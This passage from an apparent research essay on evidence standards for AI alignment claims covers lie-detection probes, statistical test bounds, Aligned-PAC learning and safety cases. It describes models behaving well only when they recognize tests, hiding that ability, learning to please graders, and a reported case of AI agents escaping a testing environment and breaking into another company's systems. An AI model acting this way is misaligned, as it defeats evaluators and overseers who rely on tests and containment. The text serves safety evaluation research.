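The requirement for causal evidence comes from interpretability research, such as Stander and colleagues' experiments with flipped signs. But access to a model's internal activity does not guarantee a better answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They varied the probes' access to each model, the number of training examples, and the size of the probes. Access to one hidden layer made an important difference, but adding further layers did not. On types of lie absent from the training data, more access did not always help, though larger probes still did better.

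### Models that recognize tests

OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. For almost any concept that training is meant to teach, a model may therefore have learned to behave well during tests instead, and ordinary tests cannot distinguish between the two.

Developers can only partly address the problem of models recognizing tests. Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it. They might still have recognized it as the kind of scenario researchers invent. Developers can also measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use. If it does no better than chance, its good behaviour in tests is stronger evidence, unless it is hiding its ability to tell them apart.

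A model could also misbehave so rarely that tests would probably miss it. If it misbehaves on one opportunity in 10,000, then 3,000 realistic tests have about a 26% chance of catching it. Developers also cannot safely test the case that worries Soares, in which a model has a real chance to seize control, so a claim about that case needs more evidence than behavioural tests can provide.

### How many tests are enough?

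Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If each test independently has probability p of showing a failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So n tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

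A model that fails more than 0.1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. This does not mean that a model that passes is 95% likely to be safe, because the confidence level describes the test and not the model. Testing several models and picking one that passes also weakens the guarantee. If a developer tests 20 versions that each fail exactly 0.1% of the time, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The developer would need to run new tests on the version that passed.

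The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. If 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 30 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, which would bound the failure rate only at about 10%.

Above all, the bound covers only the kinds of input that the tests sample. If one test in a hundred is a separating case, 3,000 clean tests include about 30 of them, and the failure rate on separating cases could still be as high as 10%. If the tests include none, the bound does not cover such cases at all.

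How many tests a developer needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. A shopping assistant that can be allowed one bad answer in 100 needs about 300 tests with no failures. If a single failure would be a disaster, the system will make a million decisions, and the developer will accept a 0.1% total chance of disaster, then the failure rate must be below one in a billion. Showing that would take about 3 billion tests with no failures. A plan for such a system needs other evidence, or safeguards that can stop a failure from becoming a disaster.

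### Aligned-PAC learning

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a standard theory of how much data a learner needs. Under an ordinary PAC guarantee, a model that does well on a sample will probably do about as well on new examples of the same kind, by the same measure. The guarantee does not cover whether that measure captures what the designers want.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) extended the theory to a collection of requirements. Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ), where the loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on an example, D is a source of examples, and τ is the highest acceptable average loss. One requirement for a self-driving car might limit how far it departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in rare emergencies. A requirement for a chatbot might allow at most 2% false answers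 to questions that most graders get wrong.

The requirements themselves come from a distribution T, which gives each one a weight. The goal of Aligned-PAC learning is a model h that minimizes

P( E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ).

The average E is over examples x from D, and the probability P is over requirements from T. The goal is to minimize the total weight of violated requirements. With a single average loss, a car could make up for worse driving in emergencies by imitating people more closely on wide, empty roads. Under this objective, it gains nothing from doing better on a requirement it already meets.

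The main guarantee concerns checking a finished model. Let R be the average squared amount by which the model's loss exceeds the threshold, counting zero where the model meets the requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the "mis-alignment gap" as

G(h) = R(all requirements) − R(training requirements).

A model that meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold by 0.2 on a tenth of all requirements has a gap of 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.004. An evaluator can provably estimate the gap to within ε, with at most a δ chance of missing by more, using a number of fresh requirements and fresh examples proportional to log(1/δ)/ε². Halving ε therefore takes about four times as much testing. In the worst case, provably no method can reduce the amount of testing by more than a constant factor. The guarantee holds however complicated the model is, as long as nobody uses the test results to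 choose or change the model.

They also give a simpler pass-or-fail check that resembles the 3/n bound. Suppose an evaluator wants 95% confidence that the model exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 1% of requirements, by weight. The evaluator draws 600 fresh requirements, tests the model on 35 examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss on each of the 600 is acceptable. Under the 3/n bound, 300 requirements would be enough. The check needs twice as many because 35 examples expose a serious violation only about half the time.

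One open problem is predicting when a model that learns to meet its training requirements will also meet others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua can measure whether this has happened but cannot predict how many training requirements it would take. They do give a method for combining several models to meet every training requirement, but it assumes that some single model could meet nearly all the requirements by a margin, and that training reliably finds a good model however the requirements are weighted.

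The second question is how to choose requirements that capture what people want. If no requirement separates what is true from what graders believe, a model that has learned to please graders will meet them all and be certified. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI system propose requirements, but warn that it may share the blind spots of the model under test. Aligned-PAC learning makes the sampling rigorous, but someone still has to think of the rival explanations for what the model learned.

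### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six industries in Britain use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI. A developer describes the system and where it will operate, then lists specific outcomes that must not happen, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. After defending its assumptions about the setting, the developer divides the system into parts and argues that they are unlikely to cause any of these outcomes, alone or together.

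The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause such harm, that safeguards would stop it, that it reliably behaves well, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought language models were very likely incapable of anything close to copying their own weights off a company's servers. By November 2026, Goyal and colleagues could cite a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking into another company's systems is different from copying one's own weights, but it is now harder for developers to argue that a system is unable to do harm.

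Claims about what training teaches matter most to the argument that a system reliably behaves well, which Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument. The developer has to show that the system behaved as intended in a wide range of reliable tests, and that it will continue to do so in use. "It learned honesty" is a reason to believe the second part. Clymer and colleagues say the good behavior could still fail to continue if conditions in use differ from those in the tests, or if the system meets a rare input that makes it misbehave catastrophically.

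In a safety case, the developer draws these claims as a chart and can give each one a probability. If a conclusion depends on four claims, and each is 95% likely given the others before it, the chance that all four hold is only about 81%. The training claim is then one premise among several, with its own evidence and chance of being wrong. Buhl and colleagues' sketch for debate shows the benefit of this format, because they left visible blanks where they had no evidence.

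Other safeguards can reduce how much evidence a training claim needs. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer who shuts down every system after catching one serious attempt to cause harm. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, a 50% chance of being caught before it succeeds, and otherwise fails undetected. The chance that an attempt succeeds before one is caught is then at most 0.02/0.52, or about 4%, however many attempts the systems would have made. That is still far too high for a catastrophe, but without the shutdown policy the chance would approach certainty as the number of attempts grew.

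Clymer and colleagues also want outside experts to write a "risk case" against the system, because developers and regulators may both overlook a danger. The proposal draws on the inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In a risk case about training, experts could propose rival explanations of what the system learned that the developer had missed. A related idea is the testbed, which would test forecasters as well as their forecasts. An auditor trains systems with known behaviour and checks whether people can predict what those systems will do.

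Outside experts need more access than companies usually give them. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only external investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

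### Two claims under the standard

The table applies the requirements to two claims about transfer: that midtraining on principles makes a model act on them in new situations, and that fine-tuning on labelled lies teaches a model to detect new kinds of lie. "Refuted" means only that the claim failed in the conditions tested.

| Evidence | Midtraining on principles | Fine-tuned lie detectors |
|---|---|---|
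| Training fit | Shown, but models without midtraining learned the demonstrated rules as well | Shown: AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 |
| Separating cases | Shown when fine-tuning examples fitted both motives | Refuted: detectors mostly followed surface form |
| Prediction in advance | Shown for one prediction, that removing worked examples would weaken transfer | Untested |
| Control training | Shown against unrelated documents; refuted by OpenAI for stories about AI in realistic tasks | Refuted: the same model without fine-tuning did nearly as well on new types |
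| Several seeds | Mostly untested | Untested |
| Changed recipe | Refuted with 2% conflicting examples | Refuted with longer training and more varied data; other methods untested |
| Higher cost of complying | Shown after ambiguous fine-tuning; refuted after 2% conflicting examples | Untested |
| New tasks | Shown in part, including for email agents | Refuted for most new types of lie |
| Causal evidence | Untested | Untested |
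| Recognition of tests | Untested | Untested |

The midtraining claim still holds, but only for choices that later training does not determine. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that documents used only in the last tenth of its models' initial training gave most of the benefit, so where the effect exists, it may take little training to produce.

The evidence is strong against lie detectors built with the recipe Hopkins and colleagues used, which adjusted a small set of added weights in Gemma 3 models. It is weaker against the general idea, because many of the labels were doubtful. A better test would first verify the model's beliefs, as *Did you lie?* does. Hopkins and colleagues did not test deception during real use or look inside the detectors to see what they had learned.

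### Objections to a strict standard

Some people will object that no other branch of engineering has to meet such a standard, and they are partly right. Regulators approve medicines without a full account of how they work, which is a good reason not to require evidence from inside the network when a plan relies only on behaviour. But medicines do need control groups and trials on the kinds of people who will take them, and many claims about training lack the equivalent. Aviation regulators also require a lower probability of failure when the consequences would be worse. The standard for training claims is stricter in one respect, since a model, unlike an engine, may behave better because it recognizes a test.

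Another objection, which is correct, is that no finite set of tests can rule out every rival. "Be honest except on the third Tuesday of March 2031" fits all the evidence for honesty collected so far, just as "grue" fits the evidence for "green". A workable standard is to count a rival only if a critic can give some reason to think a network would learn it and describe a case, relevant to the plan, where it would lead to a different result. Pleasing the grader meets both conditions, while the rule about Tuesdays fails the first. This standard depends on judgement about inductive biases, which researchers understand poorly, so it will sometimes dismiss a rival that a network has learned. Developers should take less likely rivals seriously when a failure would do more harm.

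The third objection is that concepts such as honesty have no sharp boundary, so there may be no fact about whether a model has learned one. People disagree about white lies and about what an actor asserts on stage. Developers can score a model on cases where informed people agree and report the disputed cases separately. They can also replace a broad claim with several narrow ones. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that their categories of lie do not match anything the models represent. If so, "this detector catches false denials of ability" is a better claim to test than "this detector catches lies". Carlsmith argues that a slightly different concept of honesty may be good enough, though less so for a system that searches through many plans.

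The last objection, that delay does harm, is the hardest to answer. A useful medical system helps nobody while its developer trains control models, and a careful company may lose ground to a careless one. Control training is also so expensive that Baines and colleagues could not afford to repeat most of their runs. Developers can avoid some of this delay and expense. Writing down a claim, its rivals and its predictions takes days, and a few hundred separating cases may rule out a bad claim before anyone pays for a second training run. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. A developer can also release a system for low-stakes uses, under monitoring, while it collects the rest of the evidence.

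If a failure would be limited and reversible, waiting for all eight kinds of evidence could easily do more harm than good. If the failure would be catastrophic, the case for waiting is much stronger, but a standard that only some developers follow will not stop the others from going ahead.
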